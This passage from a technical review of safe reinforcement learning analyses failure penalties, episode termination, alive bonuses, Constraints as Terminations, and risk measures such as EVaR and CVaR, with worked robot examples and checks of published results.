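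The practical algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state, simulates ten steps ahead, and recalculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far. With $H=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound corresponds to a single penalty of only about 10.6. The algorithm averages the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one, because the pessimistic version seemed to explore too little. The safety theorem therefore doesn't cover the version tested.

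Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell. The algorithm earned similar or higher returns than four safe-learning methods that didn't use a model, with far fewer failures. Part of this advantage probably comes from having a model. But the same method without the penalty ($C=0$) learned about as quickly and failed more often, so the penalty also helped reduce failures. When they set $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer failures and slower learning.

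*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the same bound without a model. It adds a network that estimates the chance of failure and reduces positive rewards in dangerous states, so the agent gets a warning before it fails. The paper compares this method with five safe-learning methods and with the plain penalty on seven simulated tasks. The method had the best returns and the fewest failures on two tasks, and fewer failures with comparable returns on three. On the other two, it had higher returns and close to the fewest failures. With the plain penalty, the agent may learn about danger too late even if the penalty is large enough in theory.

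### With random dynamics, the penalty is an exchange rate

In a deterministic system, a safe policy never incurs the penalty. With random dynamics, even the safest policy may incur it sometimes, so the penalty still affects the choice between policies meant to avoid failure.

As the penalty rises, the inspection robot switches from the stairs (10 units of time, 4% chance of a fall) to the ramp (14 units, 2%) at the break-even penalty of 200, then to the freight lift (20 units, 0.1%) at about 316. Neither number separates safe policies from unsafe ones. A penalty of a million, chosen as a precaution, would make the robot take up to 1,000 more units of time to avoid a 0.1% chance of a fall.

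Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to disturbances of limited size, such as wind up to a certain speed, if some states remain safe against every possible disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task and recommend limiting the probability of failure instead.

Thomas and colleagues outline a bound for random dynamics. They call an action safe if the best policy after it fails with probability below $p$, and assume that every other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their derivation gives a positive penalty only if $q\gamma^H>p$, so safe and dangerous actions must differ clearly in risk. They also state that $q$ can never exceed $p$, which would mean that no penalty works, but $q$ can exceed $p$ if no action has a risk between the two. With $\gamma=0.99$, $H=10$, $p=3\%$ and $q=4\%$,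 the bound, which covers every possible reward function in the range, corresponds to a single penalty of about 15,600, compared with 10.6 in the deterministic case.

### ROSARL's search for the smallest penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its failure probability, whatever the task rewards are. They consider undiscounted tasks that end at a goal or a failure, and propose

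$$D=(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{N}{\kappa},$$

or the largest ordinary loss per step, if that is greater. $N$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. $\kappa$, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of failure. (The definition has to skip pairs of policies that are equally safe, because otherwise $\kappa$ would be 0 in almost every environment.)

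For the stairs and the ramp, with a reward of −1 per unit of time, $N=14$ and $\kappa=0.02$, so the formula gives a penalty of 700. The break-even penalty is $4/0.02=200$. Both calculations divide a time by a difference in failure probability, but ROSARL uses the longest possible time instead of the extra time on the safer route. ROSARL's penalty is very sensitive to $\kappa$. If the robot could also choose between two ramps with failure probabilities of 2.0% and 1.9%, $\kappa$ would be 0.001 and the penalty would be at least 14,000.

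Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that every smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but their example contradicts this. An agent starts next to a failure state, with the goal two steps away on the other side. It can move toward either one, and each step costs 1. If moves always succeed, the safe route costs 2, so the penalty has to exceed 2, as the formula predicts.

Now suppose that 25% of moves go wrong. A failed first move takes the agent in the opposite direction, and a failed second move leaves it where it is. Then $N=2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, and the formula gives 4. The expected cost is $0.25D+1.75$ for heading for the goal and $0.75D+0.58$ for heading for the failure state, so heading for the goal is better for any $D$ above 2.33. A penalty of 3 would therefore work, which shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the smallest sufficient penalty, not its exact value.

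Computing $N$ and $\kappa$ is impractical for large problems, so the agent estimates the penalty while it learns. It records the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This amounts to assuming $\kappa=1$. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) develops the same rule and notes that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

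On a small grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They also tested it in a harder simulation, where a robot drove to a series of goals among obstacles and any collision ended the episode. A standard algorithm and two constrained ones, each with its cost limit set to zero, learned to collect rewards quickly and then crash. With the learned penalty, the robot crashed far less often but collected somewhat less reward.

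These results are encouraging, but the rule can raise the penalty with each round of learning from unrecoverable states, without limit. When a state is certain to lead to a crash on the next step, its estimated value approaches minus the current penalty. This lowers the recorded minimum, so the next penalty equals the old one plus the highest value. Designers who use the rule should log the penalty during training and cap it.

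### A penalty alone cannot enforce a limit above zero

Some designers want to keep the failure probability within a small limit. Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a penalty can't do this reliably. An agent chooses once between staying put, which earns nothing, and a move that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on the discounted failure probability is 0.01. If the agent makes the move with probability $\theta$, both its expected return and its discounted failure probability are $0.1\theta$. The best policy within the limit is therefore $\theta=0.1$.

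With a penalty $D$, which arrives one step after the reward, the objective becomes

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1D).$$

The agent always makes the move and fails if $D$ is below 10, and never makes it if $D$ is above 10. When $D = 10$, the objective is zero for every $\theta$, so the right policy ties with one that always fails and one that never takes the opportunity, and a learning algorithm may return any of them.

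The same happens with the coin toss between the stairs and the ramp, which was the best policy under a 3% limit. It is optimal only at a penalty of 200, where taking the stairs every night, with a 4% chance of a fall, is also optimal.

This is consistent with strong duality, the known result that every such problem has a penalty at which the penalised and limited problems have the same best achievable score, once the allowance for the limit is included. Strong duality guarantees that at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem respects the limit, but others may exceed it. In deterministic systems, the difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because staying inside the kernel never requires a random choice. A designer who needs a limit above zero has to measure the failure probability of the finished policy and may have to mix two policies.

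### What goes wrong with very large penalties

A designer of a deterministic system who can't calculate $D^*$ could in theory choose an enormous penalty, but this makes learning harder. If 1% of training episodes end in a fall, a penalty of 68 adds a standard deviation of about 6.8 to the undiscounted return, and a penalty of 2,150 adds about 214. To estimate the average return with a standard error of 1, the agent would need about 46 episodes in the first case and 46,000 in the second.

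*CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make policy updates noisier and the policy too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that a penalty that is too large can make the calculation unstable, while one that is too small no longer solves the original problem.

The form of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically match the constrained problem only as their size goes to infinity. Suppose the agent gains $b\rho$ by accepting a failure probability of $\rho$. With a penalty of $D\rho^2$, the best choice is $\rho=b/(2D)$ whenever this value is below 1. It shrinks as $D$ grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty of $D\rho$, the best choice is zero as soon as $D$ exceeds $b$. Subtracting a fixed $D$ at each failure gives an expected penalty of $D\rho$, so a finite penalty can match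 the constrained problem exactly.

Neural networks cause another problem because they use the same parameters for values inside and outside the kernel, which the proof treats as separate. A value of −2,000 just outside the kernel can pull down the network's estimates for safe states nearby, or the high values inside can make it underestimate the drop. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this setting. They expect the best choice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough, as in other penalty methods. It would be sensible to start near the value that the formula gives for a rough estimate of $T$, and raise the penalty only if the trained agent still chooses to fail.

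### Policies that stay close to the edge

Even a policy that never leaves the kernel can be dangerous on a real machine. The theorem allows the delivery vehicle to brake at the last possible moment, when slightly weak brakes would cause a crash.

One remedy is the bonus for varied actions that kept agents away from the cliff edge in *Viability of Future Actions*, the later paper by Massiani and colleagues. This is called entropy regularisation because the bonus is proportional to entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is. An agent that chooses among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. Next to the cliff, where one of the four is fatal, an agent that avoids the fatal action has an entropy of at most $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The temperature, written $\alpha$ in the paper, sets the size of the bonus.

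The entropy bonus makes the optimal policy give every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe. If a fatal action's value is 10 below that of the best action, its probability is $e^{-10/\alpha}$ times the best action's, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. This ratio is 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and 8% at a temperature of 4, so the designer has to raise the penalty along with the temperature to keep fatal actions rare.

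Massiani and colleagues solve this by removing the randomness after training, so the agent always takes the trained policy's most probable action. They prove that above some finite penalty, this deterministic policy is safe and matches the one they would get by forbidding fatal actions outright.

They tested the idea on two simulated machines, training without disturbances and then adding random noise to every action. A pendulum earned more the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it, and received a penalty of 90 if it tipped past 90 degrees. A one-legged hopper received a penalty for losing its upright posture, given as 500 in the text but 300 in the list of settings. For each temperature they trained 25 agents and ran each for 100 episodes. The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure. The noise column gives the largest disturbance, and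 the motor commands ranged from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The penalty stayed the same, so the large improvement from 0.1 to 0.8 comes from the temperature. At 1.0, results get worse in three of the four columns. Massiani and colleagues attribute the hopper's uneven results at high temperatures to poor solutions found during training.

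The added safety reduced performance. At higher temperatures the pendulum stood more upright but received less reward, and the hopper moved more slowly. Some hoppers learned to stand still, which the table counts as a success even though they no longer did their task. The link between entropy and resistance to noise rests on these experiments and an informal argument rather than a proof. The entropy bonus depends on how many actions are safe, not on how likely a disturbance is, so it can keep an agent away from a narrow passage that is safe in practice. When the designer knows roughly what disturbances to expect, it is more direct to add them to the training simulation and choose a penalty for the resulting failure probability.

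## Ending the episode at failure: rewards lost and penalties escaped

The penalty formulas in the last section assumed that the agent collects nothing after a failure. That zero is itself a payoff, and it replaces whatever the agent would have received by continuing. An agent that would have earned another 50 loses that 50 when the episode ends, while one that would have incurred 50 in penalties avoids them.

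Suppose the inspection robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its charger, 100 steps away, and the designer has set no failure penalty. Walking to the charger gives a total reward of −100, while deliberately falling on the first step gives −1. The best policy is to fall immediately, and without discounting it remains the best until the failure penalty exceeds 99.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots this effect for a simulated pendulum. Ending episodes early makes the problem easier to optimise when the objective consists of positive rewards, but when the objective consists of costs, it adds a false optimum at which the pendulum leaves the permitted region as soon as possible. The paper suggests either a penalty for ending or an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the end.

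### Adding a constant to every reward

The table shows the discounted return of three policies at $\gamma=0.99$. An alive bonus of 2 changes the reward per step from $-1$ to $1$.

| Rewards | Falls at once | Reaches the charger in 100 steps | Stands still for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −1 | −63.4 | −100 |
| +1 per step | 1 | 63.4 | 100 |
| +1 per step and 200 after arrival | 1 | 136.6 | 100 |

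The bonus makes falling the worst choice, but now the robot earns most by never arriving. A bonus $b$ over an episode of $T$ steps adds up to

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^T\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ when the episode ends. A bonus of 2 per step therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 200 for ending the episode, which the robot incurs whether it reaches the charger or falls. A reward of 200 after it arrives cancels the penalty only at the charger, as in the last row. Penalizing only falls would have avoided the problem.

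*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) used a survival bonus of 1 per step so that a legged robot would prioritize staying upright over following commands on difficult ground. Such a bonus can also discourage movement. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues found that one of their simulated agents, trained without discounting, learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus.

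### Failures and time limits

Training episodes also end when they reach a time limit, often a thousand steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for simulated tasks, calls this "truncation" and reserves "termination" for reaching an absorbing state. For example, if a race terminates at the finish line, the car may cross it so fast that it would crash just afterwards, but if the simulator truncates the episode there, the agent should drive as though the race went on.

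Many learning algorithms bootstrap, meaning they use one value estimate to improve another. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they move the estimate $v(s)$ towards the target $r+\gamma v(s')$. If $s'$ is absorbing, no reward follows and the target is $r$ alone. Pardo and colleagues point out that it's a common mistake to use $r$ alone at time-outs too.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step by walking steadily, so its true value at $\gamma=0.99$ is 100. It trains in episodes of 200 steps and does not observe the time step. Under the mistaken rule, the target for its value estimate $v$ is $1+0.99v$ on 199 steps out of 200 and 1 on the last, so the estimate settles at about 67. A robot that falls loses its future reward, so it underestimates the loss from falling by about a third. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the same mistake makes the robot underestimate its future penalties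 by about a third.

Using $r+\gamma v(s')$ at time-outs, as on any other step, corrects the estimate to 100. With this correction, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported significant improvements from the same correction, particularly for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

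Some tasks do end at a fixed time. The time-out should then lead to the absorbing state, but the agent has to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns 1 for reaching an exit before time runs out. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 probability of a collision that ends the episode.

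When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, at 0.8 against 0.5 for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The car should therefore wait until the last step and then overtake. A collision only removes the chance of reaching the exit later, so on the last step it is no worse than any other way of missing the exit. A designer who wants an undamaged car at the end needs a separate penalty for collisions.

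### Stopping at the first violation

Designers can also use termination to discourage behaviour that doesn't physically end anything, such as exceeding a torque limit. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, start from a task with a limit on the total cost of violations. Their early-terminated version moves the agent to an absorbing state as soon as its total exceeds the limit, which means at the first violation if the limit is zero. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, they prove that the best policy is the same as in the original task, provided the reward in the absorbing state is low enough. (The last section dealt with how large such a penalty has to be.)

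Early termination also saves the agent from learning about states it should never visit. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden and cannot be left, Sun and colleagues' bound implies that the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 100/61, or about 1.6, times as large without early termination. But the agent sees only a small part of its surroundings in short episodes, so Sun and colleagues use a network that also receives a learned summary of the agent's recent experience.

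Sometimes a person ends the episode, for example a passenger who takes the wheel from a self-driving car. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer who stops the agent at each step with probability $1/(1+e^{b-C})$, where $C$ is the discomfort accumulated so far. With $b=5$, the chance of a stop is 0.7% at $C=0$ and 50% at $C=5$. The agent must estimate what causes discomfort from when the stops occur, and it gives less weight to rewards it may be stopped before collecting. In simulated driving and simple video games, this method worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty at each stop.

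### Constraints as Terminations

A robot with dozens of constraints violates some of them almost constantly when it starts to learn. If the first violation ends the episode, every early attempt looks equally bad. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) therefore propose Constraints as Terminations (CaT), in which a violation ends future reward with a probability that grows with the violation's size.

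Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or 0 if it stays within it. The termination probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right).$$

Here $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation in each batch of training data. After each batch, the algorithm updates $c_i^{\max}$ to $\tau c_i^{\max}+(1-\tau)\max c_i^+$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. This value shrinks as the robot improves, so smaller violations still count. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the worst violation at each step matters.

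To use CaT with an existing algorithm, a programmer multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$ and replaces the yes-or-no signal for the end of an episode with $\delta$. (One sentence in the paper says to multiply rewards by $\delta$, but its algorithm correctly uses $1-\delta$.) The simulated robot carries on moving after a violation, and only the learning target changes:

| Event | Target for $v(s)$ |
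|---|---|
| Ordinary step | $r+\gamma v(s')$ |
| Failure or goal that ends the task | $r$ |
| Time-out in a task that goes on | $r+\gamma v(s')$ |
| Violation under CaT | $(1-\delta)\,(r+\gamma v(s'))$ |

Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.6 newton metres, the scale is 1.2 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta=0.125$, and a robot that would have earned 100 from then on loses 12.5. A robot early in training that would have earned only 10 loses 1.25 for the same violation, so the effective penalty rises as the robot gets better at its task.

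Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. Collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces were hard constraints, with $p^{\max}=1$. For the others, $p^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The table shows the results on flat ground. N-P3O is an existing constrained method that they reproduced.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
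|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with only hard constraints | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The first row shows that Sun and colleagues' stopping rule can prevent learning when a robot starts out violating a constraint. It does not fully test their method, because Chane-Sane and colleagues put only the stopping rule into their own algorithm. Hard limits can still work if they are introduced gradually. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) did this for a robot's physical limits so that the robot could learn the basic movement first.

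On the real Solo-12, the policies succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at four obstacles and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. They did worst at climbing stairs sideways, where they succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts and the robot often did not walk. Standing still does not exceed the torque limit, but it did reduce future reward once Chane-Sane and colleagues made following the commanded speed a constraint too. With that change, success on these stairs rose to 85%. Across all four obstacles, success rose to 90.6%, but time over the torque limit also rose, to 1.7%.

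In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) worked out the objective that this kind of scheme optimises. Let $S$ be the probability that no violation has ended the reward by a random time whose distribution depends on the discount factor. They prove that adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward adds exactly $\kappa S$ to the objective, scaled by $1-\gamma$. An alive bonus therefore sets the weight given to survival, and raising it makes the agent accept fewer violations.

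This survival probability doesn't limit the total amount of violation. Milosevic and colleagues give an example in which $S$ stays fixed while the total cost grows without bound. A violation can at most take away all future reward, so once it is large enough to do that, a larger one adds no further penalty. CaT is therefore better suited to limits that the robot should respect at every step than to a budget, such as a cap on total wear.

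### When a violation also shrinks the penalties

CaT multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$, including any negative terms. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, pointed out what this does to the penalties that robot designers normally use for power consumption and jerky movement. If the reward is a task reward $r^+$ minus a penalty $\lambda\psi$, the agent receives

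$$(1-\delta)\,r^+-\lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi.$$

A violation thus reduces the power penalty by the same fraction as the task reward. This is awkward because violations often occur when the penalty is large. For example, a joint that exceeds its torque limit usually also draws a lot of power. When $\delta=1$, the power penalty disappears.

They write every term as a non-negative reward. Instead of subtracting $\lambda\psi$ for power, they add a reward proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, which is largest at zero power and falls towards zero as power rises, at a rate set by the constant $\mu$. Ending the episode at a violation can then only reduce the return.

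A smaller penalty doesn't always make a violation worthwhile, because the violation also reduces future reward. Suppose the task reward is 0.5 and the power penalty is 0.8, so the step earns −0.3. With $\delta=0.25$ it earns −0.225, a gain of 0.075. But if the next state is worth 50, the violation also loses about 12.4 of future reward. Termination increases the total only if $r+\gamma v(s')$ is negative. If the next state is worth −10, for instance, the violation raises the total from −10.2 to −7.65.

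The rule works by preventing negative totals. For a quantity $\psi$ between 0 and 1, the penalty $-\lambda\psi$ and the reward $\lambda(1-\psi)$ differ only by the constant $\lambda$, so the rule in effect adds an alive bonus. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, since a designer could keep a penalty if the total stays positive. Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards and said this does not really restrict rewards that have a lower bound. Adding a large enough constant makes such rewards non-negative, but it can also change which policy is best, as the charger example shows.

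Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested their design on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, which had to move its gripper to a given position under lunar gravity. The average position error was 3.22 cm, and the robot broke no hard constraint in 5,000 episodes. A policy trained without the soft constraints exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the full design.

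These results support the constraints but don't test the non-negative rule, because the researchers didn't train a policy with ordinary penalties for comparison. Their preliminary version, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also used CaT and had larger tracking errors. But the new version also changed the constraints and added a reward for stability, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule. The only support for the rule is the algebra, but that is enough to make it a sensible default with CaT.

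With only non-negative rewards, the robot could in principle accumulate reward by standing still. In the lunar task, it receives at most 1.55 per second for low power, smooth movement and stability combined, and up to 5 more for holding the gripper at its target. Reaching the target also doesn't end the episode, so the robot gains nothing by delaying.

### Tasks with several phases

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in how CaT scales violations. In its simulation, a spacecraft approaches a piece of tumbling debris, grips it between two arms and stops its rotation. The spacecraft has to move at about 0.1 m/s during the approach but should stay below 0.01 m/s while gripping.

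If a single limit of 0.01 m/s applies throughout, the approach exceeds it by 0.09 m/s, which sets the scale $c^{\max}$. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 m/s during the grip then has a termination probability of only 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 0.03, so the limit has almost no effect in the phase where it matters most.

Two constraints with separate scales fix this. A loose limit of 0.08 m/s always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 m/s applies only while the arms touch the debris. The same drift now gives a termination probability of about 0.5. Most of this increase comes from the separate scale, and a factor of two comes from raising $p^{\max}$ from 0.25 to 0.5.

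With the two constraints, the spacecraft brought the debris to rest and kept its grip in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. With a single constraint whose limit tightened on contact, it succeeded in only 23.8%. The diluted scale may not explain the whole difference. Under the single constraint, an approach at 0.1 m/s is only 0.02 m/s too fast, so a later drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 m/s would still have half the maximum termination probability.

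Limits on quantities that the agent cannot yet influence need similar care. The debris tumbles freely until the spacecraft touches it, so applying a rotation limit from the start would cut the reward from the first step, whatever the spacecraft did. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore apply that limit only after contact. They also make the approach reward peak at the distance from which the arms can reach the debris, because a reward for being anywhere within range would let the spacecraft loiter there.

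## Accounting for time: repeated exposure and random stopping

A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step has a 9.5% chance of falling within 100 steps, since $1-0.999^{100}=0.095$. In general, if the chance of failure per step (the hazard) is a constant $h$, the failure probability over $n$ steps is $1-(1-h)^n$, which tends to 1 as $n$ grows for any $h$ above zero.

A limit on the failure probability therefore needs a stated horizon, as in the earlier example of the robot on a flat floor. A robot that only just meets a limit of 1% per nightly round has a 97% chance of falling at least once in a year. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the designer can allow only about 0.0028% per round.

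### Discounting and random stopping

Designers often interpret a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the task ends at each step. This interpretation is exact for expected reward. Multiplying every transition probability by $\gamma$ and assigning the remaining $1-\gamma$ to a sink with zero reward means that a reward $t$ steps ahead arrives in full with probability $\gamma^t$ instead of being multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so its expected value is the same.

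Su and colleagues show that the two are no longer equivalent when the objective is risk-averse. Their example has a single state, where each step costs 0.2. In the discounted version, the total loss is always 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2. Nothing about it is random, so every risk measure gives 2. In the other version, the process continues with probability 0.9 after each step. The average loss is again 2, but 4.7% of runs cost more than 5.8. The entropic risk is

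$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.1\,e^{0.2\beta}}{1-0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}},$$

provided that $0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}$ is less than 1. Each extra step makes a run less likely by a factor of 0.9 but raises its exponential weight by a factor of $e^{0.2\beta}$. Once $\beta$ reaches about 0.53, the weight grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, and the risk is infinite.

| Measure | Discounted | Random stopping |
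|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2 | 7.7 |
| EVaR at 5% | 2 | 11.0 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.1$ | 2 | 2.2 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.5$ | 2 | 6.1 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.53$ | 2 | infinite |

If a designer represents the chance of a breakdown with a discount factor and then applies a risk measure, the measure leaves out the risk of breakdown. The designer should instead model the breakdown as a transition to an absorbing state.

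Discounting also makes an agent with entropic risk less cautious over time. After $t$ steps, the remaining loss is weighted by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to $\beta\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the effective $\beta$ after 100 steps is 37% of its original value. The best action in a state can therefore depend on when the agent gets there.

One way to avoid this is to apply entropic risk again at every step with the same $\beta$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this version, in which some stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) is optimal. But this objective is not the entropic risk of the total discounted loss.

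### Minimising entropic risk and EVaR without discounting

Su and colleagues drop discounting altogether and assume that the process eventually ends under every policy. Let $c(s,a,s')$ be the loss on a move, and let $w(s)$ be the lowest achievable average of $e^{\beta Z}$, where $Z$ is the total loss from state $s$ onwards. With losses as positive numbers, their exponential Bellman equation is

$$w(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,e^{\beta c(s,a,s')}\,w(s'),\qquad w(\text{sink})=1.$$

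The entropic risk is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log w(s)$. The ordinary Bellman equation adds the loss $c$ on a move to the value of the next state, whereas this one multiplies $e^{\beta c}$ by the next state's $w$, because $e^{\beta(c+Z')}=e^{\beta c}e^{\beta Z'}$. The agent doesn't need to remember its past losses, because they multiply $w$ for every available action by the same factor and so don't change which action is best.

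To check whether a policy's entropic risk is finite, let $B$ be the matrix of the factors $T(s,a,s')\,e^{\beta c(s,a,s')}$ for moves between states other than the sink. The average of $e^{\beta Z}$ is a sum over all possible numbers of steps, so it contains the series $I+B+B^2+\dots$. This series is finite only if the spectral radius of $B$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the one-state example, $B$ is the single number $0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}$, so the limit on $\beta$ is again 0.53.

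Su and colleagues prove that whenever the optimal value is finite, some stationary deterministic policy achieves it. Value iteration finds this value if it starts from $w=0$, and a linear program finds it directly. If every policy has infinite risk, the designer has to lower $\beta$ or shorten the task.

EVaR is the minimum over $\beta$ of the entropic risk plus $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$, so the designer can solve the entropic problem for a list of $\beta$ values and keep the best pair of policy and $\beta$. Su and colleagues space the values equally in $1/\beta$, and a step of $\delta/\log(1/\alpha)$ keeps the error within $\delta$. Each entropic problem has a stationary solution, so the EVaR problem does too. In the one-state example, the best $\beta$ is about 0.44, which is below the limit, so EVaR is finite.

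They tested this on gambler's ruin. A gambler starts with 1 to 7 units and can bet any part of them, winning each bet with probability 0.68. The game ends when the gambler quits, reaches 7 units or goes broke. The reward is the final capital, or −1 if the gambler goes broke.

| Tail level | Optimal policy for EVaR | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | quits immediately | the starting capital |
| 0.4 | bets 1 unit at a time and quits at 1 | 1 or 7 |
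| 0.7 and 0.9 | keeps betting until broke or at 7 | −1 or 7 |

A gambler with 4 units who follows the policy for a tail level of 0.4 reaches 7 with a probability of about 91% and never goes broke. At 0.2 the gambler rejects even this gamble, and at 0.7 accepts some chance of ruin. The result at 0.7 depends heavily on the reward for going broke, which is only 2 lower than the reward for stopping with 1 unit. A designer who wanted to prevent ruin would have to lower the reward for going broke as well as choose a tail level.

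### Static and nested CVaR for a single failure

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that nested CVaR, which applies at every step, can be much more conservative than static CVaR, which applies once to the total loss. However, for a single absorbing failure with a constant hazard, nested CVaR is never more conservative than static CVaR.

Suppose the robot has a 0.01% chance of falling at each of 100 steps, a fall causes a loss of $L$, and $\alpha=5\%$. The total failure probability is 0.995%, so static CVaR is $0.00995L/0.05=0.199L$. Nested CVaR multiplies the hazard at each step by $1/\alpha=20$, to 0.2%, so its value over 100 steps is $(1-0.998^{100})L=0.181L$.

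To prove this for any number of steps, let $\varphi(x)=1-(1-x)^n$ be the probability of failure within $n$ steps at hazard $x$. For $h<\alpha$, static CVaR is $L\min(1,\varphi(h)/\alpha)$ and nested CVaR is $L\varphi(h/\alpha)$. The function $\varphi$ is concave and $\varphi(0)=0$, so

$$\varphi(h)=\varphi\!\left(\alpha\cdot\tfrac{h}{\alpha}+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0\right)\ge\alpha\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{h}{\alpha}\right).$$

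Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $\varphi(h)/\alpha\ge\varphi(h/\alpha)$. Since $\varphi(h/\alpha)$ is also at most 1, nested CVaR cannot exceed static CVaR. This is because a robot can fall only once, so a larger early hazard leaves less chance of a later fall. If $h\ge\alpha$, both equal $L$.

The order can reverse when failure follows a warning. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) compares two medical treatments, each with two stages. Each stage has a 5% chance of going badly under the first treatment and a 1% chance under the second. Two bad stages mean death, which has a cost of 1. One bad stage has a cost of 0.4 under the first treatment and 0.5 under the second.

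Du and colleagues report that at $\alpha=5\%$ static CVaR favours the first treatment, with a value of 0.43 against 0.501 for the second, while nested CVaR (which they call iterated CVaR) favours the second. But 0.501 would be correct only if a cost of 0.5 filled almost the whole 5% tail, and that cost has a probability of only 1.98%. The correct value is 0.20, so both measures favour the second treatment. The two measures do disagree in the way they describe at $\alpha=2\%$.

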